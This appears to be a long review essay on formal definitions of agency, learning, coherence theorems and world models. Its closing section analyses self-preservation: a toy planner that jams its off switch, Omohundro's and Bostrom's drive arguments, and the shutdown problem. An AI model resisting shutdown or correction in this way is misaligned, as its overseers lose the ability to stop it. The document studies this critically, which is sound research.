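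Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply the definition to reinforcement learning systems in use. Engineers usually train such a system, freeze its policy and retrain it when its performance drops. Behdin and colleagues argue that it should instead keep learning if it still receives rewards after release and cannot in practice reach the best policy. A program that has solved checkers doesn't meet the second condition and can safely stop learning. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers meets both, and each match moves a driver, which changes which matches are possible next. According to Behdin and colleagues, a version that kept learning from the results brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year.

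Choosing the basis on practical grounds makes the definition usable. In one example, the basis consists of every setting of a small network with 64 adjustable numbers. The network is a continual learner if a procedure keeps adjusting the size of the corrections and that size never falls to zero, but not if the size eventually falls to zero, because the network then settles on one setting.

They consider the objection that companies already adapt their systems by retraining them. They accept that periodic retraining is a learning rule, and that it could count as continual learning if the system itself decided when to retrain. When people decide, they treat it as outside intervention. The verdict on their own example of Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to programmers, therefore depends on what counts as part of the system. Its developers release new versions throughout the day, and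 each cycle of release and data collection takes an hour and a half to two hours. Each version is frozen while it is in use, but the service as a whole keeps learning.

### Four choices behind a verdict of agency

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues extend the argument from learning to agency. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' account into four conditions: a boundary, a source of action, a goal and adaptation. They argue that to check each condition, an observer must make a choice that the system doesn't settle. A frame is the set of all four choices.

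They illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can count as part of them or as part of their surroundings. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, one can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two.

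Moving a system's boundary can make a passive learner active without giving it a goal. The halving learner counted as passive because its answers never affected its inputs. If the boundary leaves out the list of surviving rules, the rest of the learner reads the list, deletes some rules and later reads the shortened list, so its outputs now affect its inputs. It still has no goal, because it doesn't choose deletions for their later effects. It would delete the same rules even if deleting them led to more mistakes.

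Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables an observer uses to describe causes. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator. A description that left out the ball would hide this and could make falling over look like the wall's own action. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method for finding agents also depends on this choice of variables.

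Goals are even less constrained, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. A general version of this problem arises when researchers infer rewards from behaviour. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything a system does. Researchers rule out answers like this with further principles, such as a preference for simple rewards, and Abel and colleagues count these principles as part of the frame.

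In a 1963 article, Lotfi Zadeh held that "every system is adaptive with respect to" something, and that the useful question is what a system adapts to. A policy that assigns one action to each input, such as a thermostat's, is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the assignment itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, without a formal proof or a precise definition of a frame. They recognise that the boundary may seem different in kind from the other choices, because a new boundary picks out a new system. It is consistent to say that Cursor's service learns and that one version of it doesn't, because the two statements are about different systems.

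The argument about goals is strongest when an observer can only watch. If an experimenter removes the 10 points behind the door and the planner starts going left, the goal of collecting points explains the change. A reward of zero is still consistent with the planner's behavior, but it doesn't explain why the planner changed direction. Experiments can therefore reduce the number of reasonable goals, though they can't show that only one goal is possible.

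A verdict can depend on the frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the track, and both statements are true. Physicists have a rule for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, but nobody has yet provided a comparable rule for frames of agency. Two observers who disagree may therefore have to settle what each is asking before they can compare answers.

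### How far a system and its surroundings shape each other

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel, Bowling and colleagues try to measure two aspects of agency with few assumptions. Plasticity is the extent to which a system's observations influence its actions. Empowerment, which other researchers introduced in 2005, is the extent to which its actions influence its observations. A driver has more empowerment with a full tank of fuel than with an empty one, because the driver can bring about more outcomes.

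Both quantities are measured in bits of information. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a light is red or green, and a system presses the button of the same colour. Seeing the light then gives one bit of information about which button the system will press. If the system always presses the red button, seeing the light gives none.

For longer periods, let O_{a:b} be the observations from step a to step b and A_{c:d} the actions from step c to step d, with each step's observation coming before its action. The influence of the observations on the actions is

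I(O_{a:b} → A_{c:d}) = Σ I(O_{a:min(b,i)} ; A_i | O_{1:a−1}, A_{1:i−1}), summed over i from max(a, c) to d

Each term is the number of bits that the observations from step a onwards, up to step i or step b, add about the action at step i. It assumes somebody who already knows all earlier actions and all observations before step a. This condition prevents the measure from crediting the observations with information that was available anyway. Plasticity and empowerment are then

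plasticity of an agent = the maximum of I(O_{a:b} → A_{c:d}) over a chosen set of environments

empowerment in an environment = the maximum of I(A_{a:b} → O_{c:d}) over a chosen set of agents

If each set has only one member, there is nothing to maximise, and the formulas give the influence that one agent and one environment actually have on each other.

The system that goes left three times and then right has zero plasticity, because its actions depend only on the number of steps it has taken. Reaching this verdict doesn't require choosing a basis. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is also zero for systems that always act the same way and for systems whose actions depend only on their own past actions.

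A system can have plasticity without learning. The system that presses the button matching the light has the highest plasticity possible with two buttons, but its rule never changes and it never improves. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) requires an agent that learns for ever to have a version of plasticity above zero infinitely often. A fixed system that kept responding to a random light would satisfy a requirement of this kind.

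The measure can also miss learning. Every agent in an environment without randomness has zero plasticity, because its observations can be worked out from its earlier actions. The learning robot at the fork is in such an environment, so its plasticity is zero even though it comes to prefer going right because of the 10 points it finds. Its plasticity would be positive if a coin toss before the first run decided whether the door hid 10 points or nothing. Abel and colleagues explain that a fully predictable environment could not have turned out differently, so the agent has nothing to respond to. They suggest that measuring the effect of observations on an agent's limited memory would avoid this result.

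### The mirror and the tension

In this formalism, an environment has the same form as an agent. Each maps a history to probabilities for the next symbol, and the only difference is that the agent's symbols are called actions and the environment's are called observations. One can therefore swap the names and treat the environment as an agent. The influence of observations on actions is both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment. The influence of actions on observations is both the agent's empowerment and the environment's plasticity.

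This mirror relation follows almost immediately from the definitions. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with two poker players, Alice and Bob, who observe each other's actions. How much Alice's play shapes Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity. The definitions also imply that an agent has no empowerment in an environment that ignores its actions, as the halving learner's environment does.

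Abel and colleagues also prove that plasticity and empowerment share a limit. Measured over the same stretches of actions and observations, they add up to the information the two sequences have in common beyond what earlier events provide. This sum can't exceed the information either sequence can carry. Over ten steps with two possible actions and two possible observations, it is at most 10 bits. If the actions determine all ten observations and use all 10 bits, the observations can't influence the actions during those steps.

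Their illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, a random process controls the light and the lever does nothing. The lever's control increases from room to room until, at the other end, it controls the light completely. A mouse at the random end can learn about the process but can't affect the light, while a mouse at the other end can control the light but learns nothing about the process.

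The word "tension" may overstate the theorem's result. The theorem limits the sum of plasticity and empowerment, so a system far below the limit can gain both. The limit also applies only when both are measured over the same stretches of time. The mouse can spend an hour learning at one end of the corridor and the next hour pulling levers at the other, and Abel and colleagues agree that agents may alternate in this way.

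They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This excludes the halving learner, which has no empowerment, and the system that goes left three times and then right, which has no plasticity. The thermostat is harder to classify. It has plasticity in changeable weather, because its readings influence its outputs. But its readings fully determine its outputs, so the outputs provide no information about the next temperature beyond what the readings already provide. So if we consider only the thermostat as built, its empowerment is zero. The same is true of any deterministic agent, including the planner.

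Taking the maximum over all the devices that could replace the thermostat avoids this. The thermostat's empowerment is then positive, but so is that of a broken thermostat connected to the same heater, because the measure now depends more on the connection than on the device. The broken thermostat still fails the definition because it has no plasticity. So this measure still requires choosing which alternatives to the actual agent or environment to include.

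### Does "learning" still exclude anything?

If observers could choose a basis after seeing the behaviour and then omit it from the verdict, Theorem 3.1 would support the objection that calling a system a learner is uninformative if every system learns under some description.

But once somebody chooses a basis, different systems get different verdicts. If the basis is "always left" and "always right", a system that always goes left doesn't learn, one that changes direction once learns and then stops, and one that alternates forever never stops learning. Abel and colleagues reply to the objection similarly. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning needs some arbitrary point of reference, but point out that engineers rarely choose it freely, because memory and computing power limit which networks they can build, and those networks provide the basis.

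This reply shows that the definition excludes some systems, but not that it identifies learning in the ordinary sense. The system that switches from left to right does so even if only left earns a reward. Its score then falls, so it gets worse by Mitchell's textbook definition, but the verdict under the basis is unchanged. The search in Theorem 3.1 is a pattern of change that may or may not be an improvement.

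Mitchell's definition is also relative, since it refers to a task, a measure and a kind of experience. If one may choose these freely, it too counts some odd things as learners. A stiff hinge moves more easily the more often people use it, so its performance improves with experience if the measure is ease of movement. But the hinge is not sensitive to feedback. It would loosen in the same way even if its owner wanted it stiff, whereas the halving learner would end up with a different rule if the right answers were different. Asking whether different feedback would have led to different behaviour therefore excludes the hinge without treating all measures of success as equally natural.

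### Choosing the description that predicts best

Daniel Dennett's work suggests choosing between descriptions of a system by how useful each one is. As Abel and colleagues summarise his work, one can explain a system by its physical make-up (the physical stance), by how it is designed to work (the design stance), or by its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). They suggest that one could choose a description by how well it predicts or explains.

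From the intentional stance, the planner at the fork wants points and believes its map. This description is enough to predict its route on any map without knowing its circuits. Saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom of a hill adds nothing to a prediction based on slope and gravity. If the rock comes to rest behind a small ridge, this description gives a worse prediction, because something that wanted to reach the bottom and was able to move would go around the ridge.

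How useful a description is depends partly on who is making the prediction. An engineer who has the frozen robot's code can see from it that the robot always goes right and opens the door. A visitor who has seen the robot collect 10 points a few times may predict its behavior just as well by assuming it wants the points. But the visitor's description will fail if someone moves the points, which is a reason to prefer the engineer's.

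Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice into a calculation. They describe a device directly by how its inputs lead to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each from behaviour alone:

P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = P(agent) / P(device) × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the method with the paths of an object in a simple grid world. They call the resulting probability subjective, so for them, too, whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's starting assumptions.

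One can also compare descriptions by compression, where the shorter one is better. Suppose a robot always takes the shortest route to the exit of a maze with 100 squares and irregular walls. A table of its moves needs two bits for each of the 99 other squares, or 198 bits. Naming the exit takes about 7 bits, and a procedure for finding the shortest route might take 40 more. If each extra bit halves a description's weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor, the goal-based description has about 2^151 times the weight of the table.

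The 40-bit figure depends on the language used to describe the procedure. In a language where the same procedure took 300 bits, the table would be shorter. The choice of language can decide the verdict when there is very little behaviour to describe, but it matters less as the amount of behaviour grows, because the table gets longer while the procedure stays the same length.

Kenton and colleagues' objection about a single two-way choice therefore applies to the robots at the fork too. Even when the table covers both of the planner's choices, at the fork and at the door, it takes only two bits. Mentioning a goal can't make it shorter, so the planner is classified as a device. The frozen robot makes the same two choices, so it is also classified as a device.

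More observations of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the planner from the frozen robot. But suppose an experimenter moves the points around, corrects the planner's map each time and records what both robots do in 1,000 arrangements. A table of the planner's choices could need up to 2,000 bits, so a description of how it looks for points would now be much shorter. Two bits would still be enough for the frozen robot, because it goes right and opens the door every time. Compression can therefore distinguish the two robots, but only after someone has changed what their actions lead to, as Kenton and colleagues' test requires.

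## Consistent preferences and world models: what must be assumed

Under the thin definition, any function from histories to actions is an agent, so calling a system an agent implies almost nothing else about it. A table with random entries meets this definition, though it has no beliefs, goals or particular skill. Definitions that require a goal exclude the random table, but they don't require the agent to be good at reaching its goal or to have consistent preferences. People still often assume that agents in general have consistent preferences and a model of the world. There are theorems about both, but each requires assumptions beyond agency.

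### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences amount to maximising expected utility. The preferences are between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
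- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y for this person, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the person prefers X to Y, they also prefer a gamble that gives X with some probability to one that gives Y with the same probability, provided both give the same thing otherwise.
- Continuity: if the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

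If the axioms hold, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that

X is at least as good as Y if and only if the expected value of u under X is at least its expected value under Y

For example, suppose someone prefers a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. If u is 1 for the holiday and 0 for nothing, and she is indifferent between the bicycle and a 60 per cent chance of the holiday, then u for the bicycle is 0.6. We can then infer, without asking her, that she prefers an 80 per cent chance of the bicycle (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48) to a 45 per cent chance of the holiday (0.45).

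The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms. Its conclusion holds only for people, or machines, whose preferences do.

### A money pump

The usual argument for the axioms is that breaking them costs money. Suppose a trader prefers a pear to a plum, a plum to a fig, and a fig to a pear, strongly enough to pay a dollar for each swap. She starts with a fig and 10 dollars.

| Swap | Fruit she now has | Dollars left |
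|---|---|---|
| None yet | Fig | 10 |
| Fig for plum | Plum | 9 |
| Plum for pear | Pear | 8 |
| Pear for fig | Fig | 7 |

She now has the fruit she started with and 3 dollars less. Decision theorists call her strategy dominated, because by her own standards she would have done better to refuse every offer.

This pump works because she considers each swap on its own. Suppose instead that she knows which offers are coming and that trading ends as soon as she refuses one. She can foresee that she would swap a pear for a fig, so accepting the second offer would leave her with a fig and 7 dollars. She would rather keep the plum and 9 dollars, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She prefers this result to the fig and 10 dollars she began with. Exploiting a trader who looks ahead takes a more elaborate series of offers. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that such arguments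 are compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

The trader with circular preferences is still an agent on any definition that requires only the pursuit of goals, because she chooses swaps for what they bring her. Her preferences cost her money only if somebody offers her the right swaps, and this matters to her only if she cares about money.

### Utility over whole histories

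The trader breaks the transitivity axiom only if having a fig after three swaps counts as the same outcome as having a fig and never trading. If outcomes are whole histories, these are different outcomes, and she may prefer the one with more trading. AI Impacts, a research group, compares this with air travel. A passenger who flies out and back has paid to end up where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

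With outcomes of this kind, any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. For a system whose actions involve no chance, let

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the system would take at that point, and 0 otherwise

The system always scores 1, the highest possible value. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that rewards it for twitching exactly as it does.

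In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah used this fact against the common argument that a very capable AI system would avoid dominated strategies, so it would maximise expected utility, so it would pursue goals. According to *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Shah replies that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having a goal. The comment accepts this reasoning but argues that it leaves out an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

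A utility function over histories also predicts nothing unless its form is restricted, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system will do. Suppose that the trader's utility depends only on the fruit and dollars she has at the end, and that more dollars are always better. A fig with 7 dollars is then worse than a fig with 10, so she won't go all the way round the circle if she can see where it leads. This prediction depends on the restriction, which the axioms don't supply. Anyone who expects an AI system to pursue outcomes in the world therefore needs a separate reason to think that its utility depends on them. One possible reason is that developers train it with rewards for outcomes.

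AI Impacts' overview *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that consistency is compatible with any behaviour, but argues that there is still a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force could affect the trader. If she notices that she keeps losing money, she has a reason to make her preferences consistent, but she has this reason because she already cares about money. The twitching creature loses nothing by its own standards, so it is under no such pressure.

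### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to an earlier step in the argument about AI. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to prove that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its behaviour fits expected utility maximisation. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't one, because it goes from the axioms to a utility function without involving dominated strategies. A coherence theorem would have to show that an agent that breaks any of the axioms risks following a dominated strategy.

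Completeness causes the most trouble. Suppose a collector can't rank a painting against a violin. She isn't indifferent between them either, since adding a dollar to one doesn't make her prefer it. She has the painting and 10 dollars. A dealer offers to swap the painting for the violin for free, and then to swap back if she pays him a dollar. If she accepts every swap that doesn't seem worse to her, she ends up with the painting and 9 dollars.

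She could protect herself by accepting only swaps that she positively prefers. But then a second dealer could offer her the violin for the painting and, if she accepted, the painting and an extra dollar for the violin. She would turn down the first swap and miss a free dollar.

A third rule works in both cases. Before trading begins, she looks at all the plans open to her, picks one whose result isn't worse than any other plan's, and sticks to it. With the first dealer, she keeps the painting or stops at the violin. With the second, she stops at the violin or goes on to collect the extra dollar. She never follows a dominated strategy, yet no utility function describes her preferences. Such a function would have to rank either the painting or the violin higher, or give them the same number, and if the numbers were the same, an extra dollar would break the tie.

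But an agent can use the third rule only if it has a memory and can stick to a plan. When the first dealer offers the painting back for a dollar, the collector already has the violin, and she doesn't consider the offer worse than the violin. She refuses only because she remembers that she could have kept the painting and all 10 dollars.

Critics have replied that a money pump for completeness and another for transitivity, combined with the complete class theorem, do give a coherence theorem. This reply assumes that an agent without a preference will swap in whichever direction the dealer likes, but the collector with a plan does not. In the forum discussion of *there are no coherence theorems*, another critic objects that one could equally deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley answers that he took his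 definition of a coherence theorem from earlier authors, and that none of the theorems they cite meets it.

That exchange is largely about a label. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the claim behind the label more precisely, proves that it is false in general, and then considers variations of it. Thornley seems right on the main point, that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences and so need not have a utility function.

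### Models of the world and the good regulator

Even an agent that satisfies all the axioms may be wrong about the world. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives beliefs as well as utilities from choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that one may be able to assign a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a policy that acts purely at random. Such beliefs describe the choices and need not match the environment.

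Researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and programs that generate video. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. In the theorems below, a world model is a set of probabilities that approximates how the environment behaves.

The best-known claim that agents need such models comes from *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is a device that tries to control a system. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Their theorem is much weaker than the title and also depends on several other strong assumptions. It shows that a regulator can do as well as possible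 with an output that is a fixed, non-random function of the system's state. They interpreted this function as the model.

But the function may be constant. Suppose a regulator has to keep the water in a tank at a steady level whether or not it rains, and it can close a lid over the tank. If it always keeps the lid closed, the level never changes, so the level's entropy is zero and no regulator can do better by that measure. The regulator's output is still a function of the weather, but a constant one, so it carries no information about rain. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a room that is always at 40 degrees has a perfectly predictable temperature but is uncomfortable.

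### Doing well after the environment changes

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. In their setup, an agent makes a decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on variables in the environment. Before the decision, someone may change the environment with local interventions, each of which alters one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or switching "on" and "off". She may also choose at random between several such changes, with known probabilities. She tells the agent what she has done, and it must then choose well without further training. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

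For almost all environments of this kind, if an agent has zero regret after every such change, one can work out from its choices which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. This covers every variable that can affect the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to the regret, though some weak causal links may be missing.

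The proof recovers the model by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. The two lamps can illustrate this. Suppose that the agent, without seeing either lamp, has to predict whether lamp Y is on. It earns 2 points for a correct "on", 1 point for a correct "off" and nothing for a mistake. An engineer forces X on. With probability q she leaves Y alone, and otherwise she forces Y off. If p stands for P(Y on | do(X on)), then Y is on with probability qp, and "on" is the better answer when

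2 × qp > 1 × (1 − qp), which means q > 1/(3p)

If X drives Y, p is 0.9 and the agent switches from "off" to "on" when q passes 0.37. If X has no effect on Y, p is 0.5 and the agent switches at 0.67. So an observer who knows the scoring can calculate p by watching the agent's answers as q rises, without looking at the lamps. The proof repeats this for each variable, with the others held fixed, to recover the whole causal structure. Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and it recovered more accurate models from agents with less regret.

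The key assumption is that the agent has low regret after *every* local intervention and every mixture of them. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

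Most agents don't have to meet such a demanding standard. The mouse on the ice counts as an agent for Kenton and colleagues because it would change direction if the ice or the cheese changed. To do that, it needs to know about the ice and the cheese, but not how they got there. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that has done well in only one environment, or to one whose best decision is the same in every environment, such as someone who always carries an umbrella because it is no trouble to carry.

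To simplify the proofs, Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects the utility. Their result therefore covers classifiers and predictors but not the planner at the fork, although they expect that it can be extended. A spam filter that kept its regret low after every local change would need a causal model just as an agent would, so robustness makes the model necessary whether or not the system pursues a goal.

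### Reaching many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

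The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. It doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can question such an agent about different goals can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has a probability of 0.75 and the agent does as well as possible on goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.06. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the maximum error rises to 0.09. Greater depth makes up for poor performance, so even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must have an accurate model, provided that its failure rate stays within the allowed limit.

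This proof also depends on finding a switch. Suppose that a robot on an icy floor succeeds in stepping right with probability 0.75 and slips otherwise. It has to try the step 20 times, returning to the same place each time. Before it starts, it must press either a red button, which commits it to succeeding at most r times, or a green button, which commits it to succeeding more than r times.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Best button |
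|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 79% | Green |
| 14 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 15 | 59% | 41% | Red |
| 16 | 77% | 23% | Red |

The best robot switches to red at 15, and 15/20 gives the right probability, 0.75. A robot allowed to do 40 per cent worse than the best can press either button when r is 14 or 15, but it must still press green at 13 and red at 16. It therefore switches at 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate between 0.70 and 0.80.

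Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. The environment was tiny, but the result suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work.

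### Which agents escape

Agents that look only one step ahead don't need this kind of model. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent with only immediate goals, even an optimal one, put no useful limits on the transition probabilities. A robot trying to reach a square on the next step only has to know which action is most likely to take it there. It makes the same choice whether that action works 55 or 95 per cent of the time.

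The proof does not apply to the frozen robot at the fork either, though for a different reason. The robot's route takes two steps, but it serves only one goal, and the proof requires an agent that responds to many. The robot goes right whatever anyone asks of it, so we would learn nothing by giving it other goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below one half. The limit exists because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the red and green buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would contain no information about the ice.

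Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose the robot on the ice can commit either to several successful steps in a row or to a single failed one. The probability of four successes in a row is 0.75⁴, or 0.32, which is higher than the 0.25 probability of a single failure. The probability of five in a row is only 0.24. So a robot that chooses optimally will commit to four successes rather than one failure, but to one failure rather than five successes. From these two choices alone, an observer can work out that the probability of a successful step lies between 0.72 and 0.76.

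The result holds even for agents that can't see which state they are in, which seems paradoxical. Cifuentes explains that an agent with unlimited time can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by making the right first choice and then wandering at random. It may reach a goal without knowing it, but it still needs the right probabilities to make the first choice. He suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, all policies then produce the same observations, so the agent doesn't need the probabilities.

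Handling new goals also requires less knowledge than handling new environments. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of variables is to follow each action. It doesn't need to know whether two variables that change at the same moment affect each other. For example, if nobody rewires a panel of switches and lamps, an agent could learn how often the switches light both lamps without learning which lamp drives the other. To cope with someone disconnecting a lamp, it would also need to know which one drives the other.

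### From having a model to having learned one

Both papers conclude that a capable enough agent must have *learned* a model of its environment. The proofs don't quite establish this, because they use only the agent's policy, not how it came about. A planner whose programmer gave it a complete and correct map would pass every test in the proofs without having learned anything.

The proofs also don't show that the agent has a separate internal map that it consults, because an enormous table with an entry for every goal and every history would contain the same information. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent can be said to know. They add that if an agent acts consistently on a mistaken map, their method recovers the mistaken map. For example, if the planner had been told the wrong locations for the doors,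 its choices would reveal those wrong locations.

To conclude that the agent learned, we must also assume that nobody supplied the information in advance. This is reasonable for a city, but not for the fork and the door. The information also has to be available to the learner. Richens and Everitt note that training can't produce a robust agent if the training data don't determine the causal structure. For example, a record of the two lamps doesn't determine it if nobody ever forced either lamp on or off.

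## Self-preservation and the pursuit of power: what must be assumed

The planner at the fork has a goal and a correct map, but nothing on the map can stop it. Suppose the way to the door now leads past a guard who switches the robot off half the time, in which case it gets no points. The robot can jam its off switch first, which delays the 10 points by one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking past the guard without jamming the switch is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, jamming it first is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and going left is still worth 1. So the planner jams the switch, although its only goal is to collect points.

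The guard example depends on several assumptions, and a system can be an agent without meeting them. Many writers still expect agents in general to behave like the guard. An article in Scientific American describes a machine's self-preservation as "a logical consequence" of having a purpose, because a machine that no longer works can't achieve its purpose.

### The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom

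*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates this with a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so by its own values it should act to prevent that. Omohundro predicts that, without very careful design, the robot would also copy itself to other machines and steal resources.

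In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues that some things help an agent reach almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. His argument about survival begins with an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". If the agent is still around later, it can often do something to make success more likely, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

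In both arguments, an agent has reason to resist shutdown when

(p − q) × L > c

Here p is the chance that someone stops the agent if it doesn't resist, and q is the chance if it does. L is how much the agent would lose, by its own present standards, by being stopped, and c is how much it gives up by resisting. For the planner, p is 0.5, q is 0, L is 9 and c is 0.9 (the difference between 9 points and 8.1), so the left side is 4.5 and the planner resists.

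Each assumption behind this result can fail:

| Assumption | A change that removes the planner's reason to jam the switch |
|---|---|
| The goal concerns what happens after the possible shutdown | The robot collects the points before it reaches the guard |
| The agent gives enough weight to the future | The discount factor is below 0.5, so the delay costs more than the risk |
| Success depends on this agent | Another robot will open the door, and its points count just as much |
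| The agent knows that someone can stop it | The map leaves out the guard |
| The agent can affect whether someone stops it | The guard can cut the power even if the switch is jammed |
| No other goal outweighs the benefit | The programmer deducts 5 points for jamming the switch |

The planner is still an agent after any of these changes, because it still chooses its route based on where it leads. Self-protection therefore doesn't follow from agency alone.

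Bostrom states the first assumption openly and discusses exceptions to the third. Software agents can copy themselves, so the survival of any one copy may matter little to them. He thinks that keeping the same goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, since a copy with the same goals would continue the work. Omohundro describes his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he allows that designers could give an agent a competing goal.

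The Scientific American article describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee, and which disables its off switch to make sure that it succeeds. But once the coffee arrives, a robot with no other goal has no reason to keep itself running, unless it still needs to make sure that it has succeeded.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, Utrecht University, 2018), a blog post, objects to the example of the chess robot. It argues that a chess program only searches through moves on a board, and its goal has no meaning outside that search, so the search can't include doing anything about its off switch. This is true of an ordinary chess program, which doesn't meet the fourth and fifth assumptions. Omohundro's robot, however, chooses among actions in the world. The post itself raises the possibility of a wider search space, and a program that searched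 through actions in the world could come across its own off switch.

A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice a reason to protect itself, as Bostrom points out, but its intelligence doesn't create that reason. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a related point about self-improvement, another of Omohundro's drives. Omohundro cites people who want to improve themselves as evidence, but many people don't want to. His argument therefore assumes either that advanced AI systems would have different motives from the people who lack this drive, or that those people would acquire it if they became superintelligent.

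### Three agents without the drive

A thermostat is an agent under definitions that allow an agent's goal to be chosen by someone else. It does nothing to stop its owner from unplugging it, because it responds only to temperature.

An agent that cares only about the next step has a discount factor of zero. At the fork, the points behind the door are worth nothing to it, so it goes left for the immediate 1 point. Such an agent might still avoid a shutdown that would make it lose points on the next step, but it wouldn't give up anything now to prevent a later one.

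A third agent plans far ahead but is indifferent to shutdown. Suppose the programmer awards the planner 10 points whenever the guard stops it, the same number it would have earned by going on to open the door. Walking past the guard is then worth 9 points whether or not he stops it, so the planner doesn't spend a step jamming the switch. The two amounts have to match, because if the award were 12 points, the planner would gain by persuading the guard to stop it.

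Such indifference is harder to build into a capable system. Thornley describes the shutdown problem as the engineering problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In the example, the programmer knew exactly how much the robot would lose, which is much harder to know for an agent with many options in an unfamiliar environment.

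### Resources

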